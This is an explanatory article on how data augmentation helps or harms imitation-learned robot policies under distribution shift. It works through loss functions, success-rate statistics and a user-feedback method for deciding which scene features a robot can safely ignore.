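# Data augmentation against distribution shift in imitation-learned robot policies: when it helps and when it harms

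## How a robot trained by imitation fails in a new setting

Imitation learning trains robots from examples. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until it outputs similar movements when it receives the same images. Engineers use the method for jobs that are hard to program with explicit rules, such as folding a shirt or wiping a whiteboard. A robot that works well in the room where the examples were recorded may fail in another room, with a different object or under different lighting. One response that needs no new recordings is data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the existing ones, for example with the table in a different colour, to make the training data more varied. The copies help if the alteration should not change the robot's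 movements, but otherwise they train the robot to do the wrong thing.

*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the failure with a household robot trained in a factory on ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner asks for "my mug", which is glass, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones, so the reach and grip that worked in the factory would have worked here too. The robot fails because the table is visible through the glass and the glass catches reflections, and nothing in the training data looked like that. The owner is unlikely to guess this by watching, since the table or the mug's position on it could equally be the cause.

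### Learning from demonstrations

Each recording is a demonstration, a sequence of observations and actions in which the task succeeds. *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-armed robot. Each observation consists of three camera images, a written instruction and 17 numbers for the positions of the joints, grippers, head and lift. Each action is 16 numbers that set the target position, orientation and grip of both hands. The controller runs at 20 steps a second, so the average demonstration, which lasts 144 seconds, has nearly 2,900 steps.

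A policy is the learned function that maps what the robot observes, and any instruction, to an action. The plainest way to obtain one is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a long list of questions with known answers. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\big].$$

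Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations. Each entry contains the observations up to that moment, $h$; the task, $g$, such as "get my mug"; and the action the person took, $a$. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable network weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability it assigns to the person's action. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the entries. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that entry's loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Some policies output a single action instead of probabilities, and then the loss measures the distance between the predicted and recorded actions. For instance, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) minimises the absolute difference between predicted and recorded joint positions.

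The formula has no term for whether the mug reaches its destination, and it averages only over $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains no glass mug, training does not directly constrain what the policy does when one appears. The policy may or may not generalize sensibly from ceramic mugs.

Many current policies learn from much more than demonstrations of their own task. A vision-language-action model, such as the π0.5 model that Zheng and colleagues used, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Developers pretrain it on images, text and robot data, then train it further on demonstrations of the particular task. Even with this broad pretraining, such models are still highly sensitive to an object's shape, position and appearance, to lighting and surroundings, and to the wording of the instruction, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability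 of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026).

### Where the mismatch comes from

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. It can come from the scene, the user's wishes or the robot's own errors.

Peng and colleagues call a change in the scene, such as the glass mug, a state shift. People can find such changes hard to notice. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy before and after their lab was reorganised. With the shirt in the same starting positions, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before and 0 of 8 afterwards. They suspected a distribution shift but did not isolate its cause. The success rates of newer models fall as steeply. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, in which changing the camera's viewpoint cut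 the success rate of a vision-language-action model with a single external camera from 95.3% to 16.8%.

The user's wishes can change while the scene stays the same. For example, the factory may have trained the robot to bring apples when told to "get the fruit", while the owner means any fruit. Peng and colleagues call this a reward shift, where reward is a numerical score of how well the robot does what someone wants. The mug example has the same ambiguity, because camera images can't show whether the owner counts the glass vessel as a mug. If the owner regards it as a cup and wants a proper mug, the robot should leave it where it stands, and training on copies of the demonstrations with every mug changed to glass would teach the robot to do the opposite.

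Drift is the robot's departure from demonstrated situations through its own small errors, and it can happen without any change in the scene or the instruction. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph it sees. But when a robot closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next image shows a badly held mug, which no demonstration contains, and the next action is likely to be worse. Gao and colleagues call this policy-induced distribution shift. Researchers have known about it since 1989, from early work on self-driving vehicles. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that learns from human drivers to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, so the policy learns to repeat its last action and keeps braking once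 it has braked by mistake.

A theorem of Ross and colleagues from 2011, which Spencer and colleagues restate, bounds the damage:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

$J$ is the expected total cost of a run, which can be read as the number of steps that go wrong. $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $T$ is the number of steps in the task, and $\epsilon$ is the policy's chance of error per step in situations like the demonstrated ones. $T$ is squared because the policy can make an error at any of the $T$ steps, and one error can spoil all the steps that remain. With 100 steps and an error chance of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 bad steps. If one error did not lead to others, the expected number would be 0.1. This bound is a worst case for problems with discrete choices. For continuous motion, such as an arm's, the error can grow exponentially with the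 length of the task, and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). The paper proposes executing several predicted actions in a row, and exploring while recording so that the demonstrations also contain corrections.

Changing the scene in a recording does little to reduce drift directly, because it adds no examples of recovering from an error. It may help indirectly by preventing the first error, which is more likely in an unfamiliar scene. Even a small error in reaching for the glass mug can grow until the robot hits the coffee table.

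### What more demonstrations cost

The obvious fix is to record demonstrations with glass mugs, in other rooms and under other lamps, but each new demonstration takes people's time. Two operators working for Zheng and colleagues needed four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations. That is 64 person-hours for 24 hours of recordings, or 6.4 minutes of labour per demonstration, including preparation, resets and breaks. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 38 demonstrations per person-hour, with two people working at once, and *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets. Differences in the tasks and in how time was counted probably explain most of the eightfold spread.

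Collecting demonstrations takes even longer when several features of a scene vary, because the number of combinations multiplies. Five features with four variants each make 1,024 combinations. One demonstration of each would take nearly 14 hours at the fastest of these rates and about 109 hours at the slowest. Engineers can often use only a sample of the combinations, but they would have to collect new demonstrations for every task.

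### Two substitutes for recording

Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing demonstrations to the training data. An engineer or an image-editing program changes one concept in the scene and keeps the rest. A concept is a nameable feature, such as an object's colour, its material or the presence of a second object. Peng and colleagues describe this as recycling, since the actions that picked up a ceramic mug are reused with images of a glass one. One recording can be turned into many copies using only computer time. The copies are valid training data only if the correct action is the same before and after the edit.

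Domain randomisation uses little or no real recorded data. Engineers build the task in a simulator and generate training data while varying its appearance, layout or physics at random. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues randomised textures, lighting and camera settings for a grasping task. Later work randomises more properties. *SimVLA* (2026), on robots that move around a kitchen, shifts the camera by a few centimetres and tilts it by up to five degrees, varies the height of the cabinets and the position of their handles, gives objects any colour and a mass between 100 and 500 grams, and changes the lighting. Jin and colleagues explain that the simulator need not match reality exactly, so long as the randomised range is wide enough to include real conditions. If the robot then works in the real world without any real training data, researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

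Simulated demonstrations take longer to set up than demonstrations by hand, but each one then takes far less time to produce. In the experiments of *DREAM* (2026), the first simulated demonstration took 36 minutes on one task and 95 on another, and each further one took a few seconds. Simulation was faster overall beyond 73 demonstrations on the shorter task and 168 on the longer.

Simulation and editing recordings differ most in where the action comes from. Suppose the variation moves the mug ten centimetres to the left. A simulator holds the exact coordinates of every object, so a planning program can compute a new reach, and the simulator can run it and check that the mug ends up in the gripper. These attempts can fail, and in *DREAM* only about a third passed the checks. Editing a recording changes the image but not the action, so the image shows the mug on the left while the action still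 reaches for the old place. Training on that pair teaches the robot to miss. Engineers can fix this by relabelling, which means computing a new correct action for the altered copy. For a change of colour or material, the old action usually still fits, so editing is enough.

However, the simulator only approximates real physics and images, and Jin and colleagues note that policies trained in simulation often do worse on real robots. An edited recording keeps the friction and camera noise of the real event. Neither method shows whether the owner counts a glass vessel as a mug.

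### Reading a success rate

Researchers judge a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. They have to define completion beforehand, because observers can disagree about it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two judged the attempt a failure and the third judged it a success.

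Experimenters measure the effect of distribution shift by comparing a policy's success rate under familiar conditions, close to the demonstrations, with its rate under shifted ones. From the shifted rate alone, they could not tell whether a policy copes badly with novelty or never mastered the task. Zheng and colleagues trained π0.5 on 600 human demonstrations of five tasks. Its success rate averaged 68.4% under familiar conditions and 46.8% when they changed object positions, lighting or background.

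Both numbers are estimates. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, treat each attempt as the toss of a biased coin whose true bias nobody knows. Experimenters seldom toss it often: 10 to 60 times per setting is usual, because a person must reset the scene after each attempt and large policies run slowly. Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to trials of this size, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result at 95% confidence:

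$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For an observed rate of $\hat p = 0.7$ over $n = 10$ attempts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is $(0.892 \pm 0.343)/1.384$, so the true rate could lie between 40% and 89%. With the same observed rate over 50 attempts, the interval is still 56% to 81%.

Margins this wide hide most modest improvements, but not large effects. The shirt-folding robot's fall from 13 of 20 to 0 of 8 is still clear, because the interval for the earlier result starts at 43% and the interval for the later one ends at 32%. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 attempts with each. Even *RoboLab* (2026), where the attempts are simulated and easy to repeat, ran only 10 per task,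 and it advises at least 100 for claims about a single task. Conditions also change between sessions. Zheng and colleagues tested one unchanged policy in two sessions of 500 attempts and got success rates of 24.0% and 26.0%. Readers often can't calculate the margin at all because the number of attempts is missing. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found the number of attempts behind a success rate in only 70.

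## When one demonstration can stand for many

An altered copy of a demonstration may keep its recorded action only if the best action is the same before and after the change. In symbols, let $e$ be an edit, such as turning a ceramic mug into a glass one, and let $a^*(h,g)$ be the best action for observations $h$ and task $g$. The condition is

$$a^*(e(h), g) = a^*(h, g)$$

at every step of the demonstration. *RoboAug* (2026) states it in much the same way, by dividing what the robot sees into information the task depends on and scene factors that leave the ideal action unchanged.

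The best action depends on the user, as with the glass mug, and on the scene. Peng and colleagues treat a new object near the robot as task-irrelevant if it is out of the way and as task-relevant if it blocks the route. A feature's relevance can also change partway through a task. If a robot fetches mugs and then shelves them by colour, colour does not affect the reach or the grip but determines the last movement.

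Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward, needs a stricter condition. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) requires an edit to preserve the expected future reward of every possible action, good or bad. Adding a vase at the far end of the table breaks that condition, because sweeping the arm that way now causes damage. But the best reach for the mug stays the same, which is all imitation learning needs, since its data contains only the actions a person chose.

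### The augmented loss

Augmentation changes the behavioural cloning loss by adding a second average, over edits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid e(h), g)\big].$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is a probability distribution over edits, usually including one that leaves the image unchanged. The edit acts on the observations $h$ but not on the action $a$. Relabelling would change $a$ as well.

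Suppose half the edits change the ceramic mug to glass. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 for the ceramic mug and 0.01 for the glass one, the average loss is about 2.4. The policy can lower this substantially only by learning to reach for the glass mug too. Engineers seldom compute the average over all the edits. They usually draw one random edit each time training reads an entry, which amounts to the same thing over many passes. Others prepare a fixed set of copies. *ReShoot* (2026), for example, re-renders each recorded demonstration seven times with the objects in different colours.

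The formula includes no check that the edits are valid. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) warns that badly chosen edits make the augmented loss a poor estimate of the error at deployment, and that the resulting bias can outweigh the benefit of augmentation.

### How many recordings it saves

Peng and colleagues ran some of their experiments in VIMA, a simulated tabletop where an arm picks up an object and puts it on a target. The objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Suppose a person demonstrates the task once with a green block. If only colour is irrelevant, copies of that demonstration cover 81 cases. If shape is irrelevant too, they cover 81 × 29 = 2,349. Recording 2,349 demonstrations by hand would take about 31 to 251 hours at the rates given earlier.

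One recording can cover every variant of the irrelevant features, but engineers need a separate recording for each combination of the relevant ones. In the earlier scene with five features and four variants of each, one recording covers all 1,024 combinations if every feature is irrelevant. If one feature is relevant, such as the object's position, engineers need four recordings, each covering 256 combinations.

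These counts are upper limits. An action in VIMA consists of a place to pick up and a place to put down, so a block and a bowl may need the same action. A hand with fingers grips them differently, so shape matters. A user may also accept only some variations of a concept such as colour. Peng and colleagues mention someone who might accept blue and green but not red. For that person, a demonstration with a blue object can also stand for one with a green object, but a copy recoloured red is an error.

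### Why ignoring a concept reduces the data needed

Covering 2,349 cases with copies of one demonstration is not the same as having 2,349 demonstrations, because every copy contains the same reach by the same person. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) gives an early statistical account of what the copies do contribute. It covers edits that form a group, such as rotating an image's colours around the colour circle. In a group, each edit can be undone, and applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying another edit in the group. The theory assumes that edited data is exactly as likely as the original and has the same correct answer.

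Now let $f(X)$ be anything computed from the data $X$, such as one number in a trained model, and let $\bar f(X)$ be its average over all edits. The average has the same expected value, and its variance obeys

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \operatorname{Var} \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_e f(e(X))\big].$$

The last term is the variation that comes from the edit alone, such as whether the mug happened to be green or blue during recording. Averaging removes that term and leaves the rest. In one of their examples, the task is to estimate 100 numbers from noisy measurements, knowing that the list reads the same backwards as forwards. The first and last numbers are equal, as are the second and second to last, and so on, so each number has two measurements instead of one. Averaging each pair of measurements cuts the average squared error in half.

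How many copies does this take? Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, found that for a class of simple estimators the error is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n\,k},$$

where $n$ is the number of original examples and $k$ the number of random edits applied to each. $r$ counts the quantities the model has to estimate, and $r_{\text{inv}}$ counts those that remain if it ignores the varied concept. Without augmentation the error is about $r/n$.

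Suppose a policy is a table with a separate entry for each of VIMA's 2,349 combinations. Ignoring colour leaves 29 entries, so the error can fall 81-fold, and it takes about 81 randomly recoloured copies to get most of that gain. A model that responds more smoothly to colour needs fewer copies. If each shape's entry depends on colour only in proportion to the amounts of red, green and blue, the model has 87 quantities to estimate, and about three random hue rotations are enough. The possible gain is then only threefold, because such a model would already generalise fairly well across colours.

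The term $r_{\text{inv}}/n$ does not contain $k$, so adding copies cannot push the error below it. Only new demonstrations raise $n$. Copies of one reach in 81 colours train the policy to ignore colour, but they do not show it how to reach from the other side, and they repeat any mistake the demonstrator made 81 times. Tahmasebi and colleagues also proved that making a model exactly invariant to a concept can require every edit in the group, so a policy trained on a sample of colours may still react slightly to colour.

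These theorems apply only loosely to robot policies. They cover estimators much simpler than the neural networks those policies use, and they assume independent examples, whereas consecutive steps of a demonstration are nearly identical. *RoboAug* offers a similar argument only as informal motivation, partly because nobody has established that its augmented samples are independent.

A more serious problem is the assumption that edited scenes are as common as the originals. Engineers make copies with glass mugs because the data has none. There is no general theoretical answer to whether edits that lead outside the data help or hurt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) concluded that they may still help, while *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presented a case where they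 hurt. A robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, on a surface whose two sides always had different shades of grey. The researchers built one network to respond to a mirrored scene with the mirrored action. Mirrored scenes never occurred in the data, because mirroring swaps the shades, so the built-in symmetry never contradicted a demonstration. Even so, this network succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one. It could not tell left from right directly, so it had to learn which shades belonged on which side.

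Chen and colleagues showed that averaging over edits that are only approximately valid still reduces variance but adds a bias, which can grow with the difference between edited and original data. More demonstrations reduce the variance but not the bias, so a slightly wrong edit can help a policy trained on ten demonstrations and harm one trained on ten thousand. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, 2022) studies how many examples guarantee an accurate predictor. It finds that when no available model fits all the altered data, the best possible method has to treat edited copies and originals differently, whereas plain augmentation mixes them.

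### What happens when the varied concept matters

If the concept is relevant, the augmented copies contradict the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues calculated the best performance a model can then achieve. A model trained with squared error outputs the average of the conflicting answers, and a classifier outputs the most common one. They tested this with behavioural cloning on a mixture of two tasks. Mirroring the scene was harmless when the robot stacked a triangle on a cube, but wrong when it sorted objects to the left and right. For a mirror-symmetric network, the theoretical maximum success rate is 75% if half the tasks are sorting and 50% if all are. The measured rates were close to this maximum, while an ordinary network's success rate stayed roughly constant whatever the mix of tasks.

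The harm from colour edits depends on how large they are. The following example is a calculation from the definitions above, not an experiment. A red ball and an otherwise identical blue ball lie 20 centimetres apart, with the red one on the left half of the time, and the instruction is "pick the red ball". Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240, so red and blue are 120 degrees apart. Each edit shifts each ball's hue independently by a random angle of up to $d$ degrees in either direction and keeps the recorded action.

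As long as $d$ is below 60, the two ranges of colour do not overlap. Every edited image still shows which ball was red, and the policy learns to treat orange and pink as red. Above 60 the ranges overlap. At $d = 90$, each range is 180 degrees wide and shares 60 of them with the other. A ball's new hue falls in the shared part one time in three, and both balls' hues do in one image in nine, where the policy can do no better than chance at identifying the ball that was red.

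| Largest shift $d$ | Edited images that no longer show which ball was red | Best possible success on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0% | 100% |
| 90° | 11% | 94% |
| 120° | 25% | 88% |
| 150° | 64% | 68% |
| 180° | 100% | 50% |

The balls have their ordinary colours in use, and the ideal policy's accuracy on these drops abruptly. With shifts of up to 120 degrees, it can still tell a plain red ball from a plain blue one. Beyond 120, the same picture could equally show a blue ball shifted to red beside a red ball shifted to blue, so the policy is right half the time. At 180, the two colour ranges coincide, and colour carries no information in any image.

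The robot's action then depends on the loss. Aiming at the midpoint puts the gripper 10 centimetres from the correct ball, for a squared error of 100. Always aiming at the left ball gives an error of 0 half the time and 400 the other half, for an average of 200. Training with squared error therefore sends the arm to the empty space between the balls. With absolute error, every point between the balls has the same average loss, so training gives the robot no reason to aim at either ball. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, describe the same averaging wherever demonstrations contain several distinct actions for one observation. In *ABC* (2022), where the demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and 1, plain behavioural cloning settled on −0.07.

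A policy that outputs probabilities minimizes its loss by giving each ball 50%. Its average loss is then 0.69, compared with 1.2 if it gives one ball 90%. The robot picks up a ball without hesitating but chooses the wrong one half the time, which is harder to notice than an arm that closes on nothing. Datres and colleagues show that even these policies can choose an action between the two options, because a sampler that varies smoothly from one random draw to the next has to pass through the space between them or neglect one of them.

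Shifting the hue of the whole image by one random angle, by contrast, keeps red and blue 120 degrees apart, so the image still shows which ball was red, even at $d = 180$. The policy can use this only by comparing colours within the image, since a ball's own hue no longer identifies it. The policy may not learn to do this, and if it does, it still has not learned what red is. Green lies 120 degrees from red in the same direction as red lies from blue, so a policy that learned the comparison from red and blue balls would pick the green ball when shown a red ball beside a green one. It might instead compare the ball with the table or the gripper, which would work until the robot moved to a different table.

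A simulated kitchen task in *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) shows a loss of this kind. A green light on a stove means that the robot should take the pot off, and a red light means that it should put butter in the pot. A policy trained with random colour changes to the whole image succeeded 25% of the time with the green light and 19% with the red. A policy trained with colour changes only to the objects being handled, not the light, succeeded 88% and 71% of the time. The two policies also processed images differently, so the choice of edits may not explain the whole gap. However, *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) also found that naive colour augmentation weakened a policy's ability to tell colours apart.

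### Four conditions for a benefit

Augmentation should reduce the number of demonstrations needed when it varies something that is irrelevant to the task but shifts in deployment, the edits are faithful, and the model can learn the added variety.

The recorded action must be correct for the edited scene and its instruction together, so engineers can make some edits usable by changing the instruction too. Recolouring the red ball green makes the recorded reach wrong if the instruction remains "pick the red ball". If the instruction changes to "pick the green ball" and the other ball stays blue, the reach is correct again.

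A faithful edit changes the intended concept and preserves everything the action depends on, even if the result doesn't look like a photograph. During training, Qi and Yang painted the selected objects in a single flat colour, without shading. Across seven simulated tasks with unseen object colours, their policy averaged 72.5% success, compared with 35.1% for the best of the other methods. The flat patches kept each object's outline and position, which were enough to guide the arm. A realistic mug with its handle on the wrong side would be a worse edit, because the recorded grip would miss the handle.

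Adding variety can hurt a policy even when every copy is correct, because one network has to fit all of it. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that adding demonstrations under some conditions, such as a particular camera position or table height, could lower performance under others. The added demonstrations were new recordings, but copies also shift the balance of the training data, and too much variation in simulation can hurt performance. Too little variation is also a problem, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that edits chosen to preserve the best action, such as slight cropping, may not be diverse enough for a policy to generalise.

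Finally, the variation has to match a change that the robot will meet. If a policy already copes with different camera positions, adding more of them helps little, and varying the table's height might help much more, according to *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025). Engineers can sometimes measure the change in advance. For *SimWeaver* (2026), researchers took photographs with several cameras of the same model at identical settings and found that the balance between red and green differed by up to 39 units on a scale of 0 to 255. To cover such differences, they shifted hues in training by up to 54 degrees in either direction, just under the 60 degrees at which the hues of independently recoloured red and blue balls would begin to overlap.

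## Asking the user which differences matter

An edited copy of a demonstration is valid only if the edit leaves the user's preferred action unchanged, and a manufacturer cannot know whether each user counts a glass vessel as a mug. In Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (Peng et al., 2023), the user decides after the robot has failed in their home. A program looks for the concept behind the failure, and the user says whether that concept matters. The policy trains on copies that vary the concept only if the user says it doesn't matter. The experiments are dated and used small policies in simulated scenes, but work from 2025 and 2026 still divides the job between program and person in similar ways.

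### What owners get wrong without help

The simplest approach is to ask the owner to list the concepts that matter. Peng and colleagues tried this in a pilot with five people, who each saw five tasks in VIMA, the simulated tabletop with 29 shapes and 81 colours. None of the five picked the right concepts more often than chance.

Two of them marked too many features as relevant. For the task of putting a flower on a pan, they included the colours of both objects along with the shapes, because they could not tell how colour would affect the robot. The other three marked too few. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they marked the pan's colour but not its shape. With a pan in front of them, they did not consider that the robot might face a blue bowl next time.

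Leaving out a relevant feature does more harm than listing an irrelevant one. An owner who wrongly marks colour as relevant gets no recoloured copies and has to record more demonstrations. An owner who leaves out shape gets copies in which a blue bowl or a blue star replaces the pan, and the robot learns to put things on any blue object.

### Finding the smallest change that explains the failure

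A counterfactual demonstration shows the owner what change would have let the robot succeed. Someone who watches the robot crash with a glass mug, then fetch a ceramic one from the same spot on the same table, can see that the mug's material caused the failure, not the table.

To find such a run, a program needs to know what the robot should have done. The owner therefore demonstrates the task once, in the scene where the robot failed. The program then solves

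$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |a_t^{\text{cf}}-a_t^{h}|<\epsilon\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $s_0$ is the scene at the start of the failed attempt, $\Delta\phi$ is an edit, and $s_0^{\text{cf}}$ is the scene after the edit. $\Phi$ turns a scene into a list of concepts, namely which objects are present and the colour, shape or material of each. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if concept $j$ of object $i$ differs between the two scenes and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of concepts changed. $a_t^{h}$ is the owner's action at step $t$, and $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene. The two actions must stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each other at every step.

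If the program didn't minimise the edit, it could turn the whole living room back into the factory, which would restore the right actions without explaining the crash. Several small edits may work equally well. For example, covering the coffee table with a plain cloth might prevent the crash as reliably as swapping the mug. This is one reason to show the edit to the owner before acting on it.

The constraint measures how closely the policy's movements match the owner's, regardless of whether the robot completes the task. Suppose the owner reaches for the mug from the left, while everyone in the factory reached from the right. Then no edit brings the policy's actions close to the owner's, even if the robot would fetch a ceramic mug without trouble. The experiments did not test this case because they replaced the owner with an "oracle" demonstrator that already knew how to do the task.

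The search also takes a lot of computation. Peng and colleagues first checked whether an object's presence affected the policy at all, then tried the edits exhaustively. In a VIMA scene with two objects, there are 216 ways to change one shape or colour and 16,144 ways to change two. The program has to run the policy from the start for each candidate. It needs a simulator rather than an edited photograph of the starting scene, because every movement changes what the camera sees next.

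In the later paper *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), a program is limited to 400 simulation runs. It uses a third of them to find a minimal set of scene elements that alter the outcome when changed, then randomly varies only those elements to find a scene without the failure. This method requires an automatic test for failure but no demonstration.

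### Fetching the glass mug, step by step

In the owner's home, the full procedure runs as follows.

1. The robot tries to fetch the glass mug and crashes into the table. The owner reports a failure.
2. The owner steers the arm to the mug and brings it back, which gives the system one demonstration.
3. The program edits the starting scene and runs the policy in each version. With a ceramic mug in the same place, the policy moves as the owner did.
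4. The owner sees the failed run, the successful run and the concept that differs between them, and says whether the mug's material should affect what the robot does.
5. If the owner says no, the program copies the demonstration once for every material on its list and keeps the recorded actions. If the owner says yes, it makes no copies.
6. The policy trains further on the demonstration and any copies, and the robot tries again. The procedure repeats for as long as the owner reports failures.

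The owner's recording already shows the robot how to fetch a glass mug from that spot, so the program makes copies in which the mug is ceramic, metal or wooden. These copies prepare the robot for mugs it hasn't seen and keep it from associating the new movement only with glass.

The user can reasonably give the opposite answer in step 5. In a shared flat, "my mug" may be the glass one because the ceramic ones belong to someone else. Augmented copies that show ceramic mugs would then teach the robot to take a flatmate's mug.

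### Testing the diagnosis on people

The experiments covered three simulated domains. In 2D Navigation, an agent has 20 steps to reach a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it has 35 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In these two domains, colour is the only visual concept, most objects have four possible colours, and each policy was first trained on ten demonstrations. In VIMA, both shape and colour vary.

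To make the policies fail, Peng and colleagues gave an object a new colour or shape, added a new object, or changed something outside the list of concepts, such as the goal's position. The wording of the task determined whether a new colour mattered, as it did for "go to the yellow goal" but not for "go to any goal".

Twenty people each completed 12 tasks, in which they named the object and the concept that had caused the failure, or answered "none" if the cause was not on the list. People who saw a counterfactual demonstration were more accurate in all three domains (p < 0.001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most concepts.

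This result is less surprising than it looks because the program finds the concept before it asks the participant. The successful and failed runs start from scenes that differ only in that concept, so the participant just has to spot the difference.

The study's design is also unclear. Peng and colleagues call it between-subject, which would mean that each person saw only one condition. But in their description of the procedure, participants first diagnose a failure from the robot's behaviour alone, then see the counterfactual and answer the same questions again. If so, some of the improvement could come from a second look at the same problem. The number of responses does not resolve this, because 20 people with 12 tasks each would give 240 answers if they answered once per task and 480 if they answered twice. In either case, the significance test treats the answers as independent, although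 each person gave at least 12.

The program cannot tell whether the concept matters, so the participants' judgements of relevance are more informative. When the concept mattered to the task, they rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. They answered differently when the same kind of change was irrelevant, so they were not approving every suggestion. Eight of each person's 12 tasks involved a changed or added object, and the concept was relevant in half of those, so the 79% probably comes from about 80 judgements. That gives a Wilson interval of roughly 69% to 86%, or somewhat wider if each person's answers tend to be alike.

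In the remaining 21% of cases, the owner's approval would have created invalid training data. If the concept is colour in VIMA, one wrong answer produces 80 recoloured copies with the wrong action beside a single correct demonstration. Participants also had an easier job than an owner would, because the experimenters gave them a written goal, such as reaching the blue object, and they only had to apply it. Owners have to work out what they want, often in a case they have never considered.

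### What the answers were worth in training

The last experiment compared four ways of choosing the copies used to adapt a policy. With no human feedback, the program varied all possible concepts at random. With unaided feedback, it used the accuracy of people who had seen only the robot's behaviour, and with counterfactual feedback, that of people who had also seen the successful run. With perfect feedback, it always varied the right concept. Peng and colleagues tested each adapted policy on ten new tasks and found that more accurate feedback led to more efficient learning.

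In the two human conditions, the program varied the correct concept as often as people in that domain had named it and a random concept the rest of the time, rather than using any participant's answers directly in training. If varying the correct concept helps at all, this procedure almost guarantees the order of the results. It gives no information about the mistakes people actually make, such as leaving out the shape of a pan.

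The comparison also covered only changes that were irrelevant to the task. In those cases, a program that varied whatever concept the search found without asking the owner would have done about as well as perfect feedback, provided the search was right. The owner's answer is most useful when the concept is relevant, because it prevents invalid copies, but the experiment did not include that case. If half of the failures in a home involved relevant concepts, varying the concept every time would create invalid copies after half of all failures. Asking people who correctly reject 79% of the relevant concepts would reduce that to about one in ten failures. This estimate assumes that owners judge as well as the participants did, and nobody measured how much the remaining errors harm the policy.

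The method is also limited outside a simulator because it assumes that the list of concepts includes the cause of the failure and that an image editor can change each concept without altering anything else. A real living room contains many more objects than a VIMA table, and its owner may care about something the list omits. The policies were also easy to repair because drift hardly arises in VIMA, where each action is a complete pick-and-place movement.

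### Hiding irrelevant features instead of varying them

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), part of the same group, replaced the owner's answers with a language model's in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*. They also replaced copying with masking, which removes irrelevant features from the policy's input. They gave GPT-4 the instruction, such as "bring me the heart", and a description of the VIMA environment, then asked whether the target object could have each shape and each colour, a total of 110 yes-or-no questions per instruction. A program set the pixels of every matching object in the camera image to one and the rest to zero, and the policy learned from these black-and-white masks.

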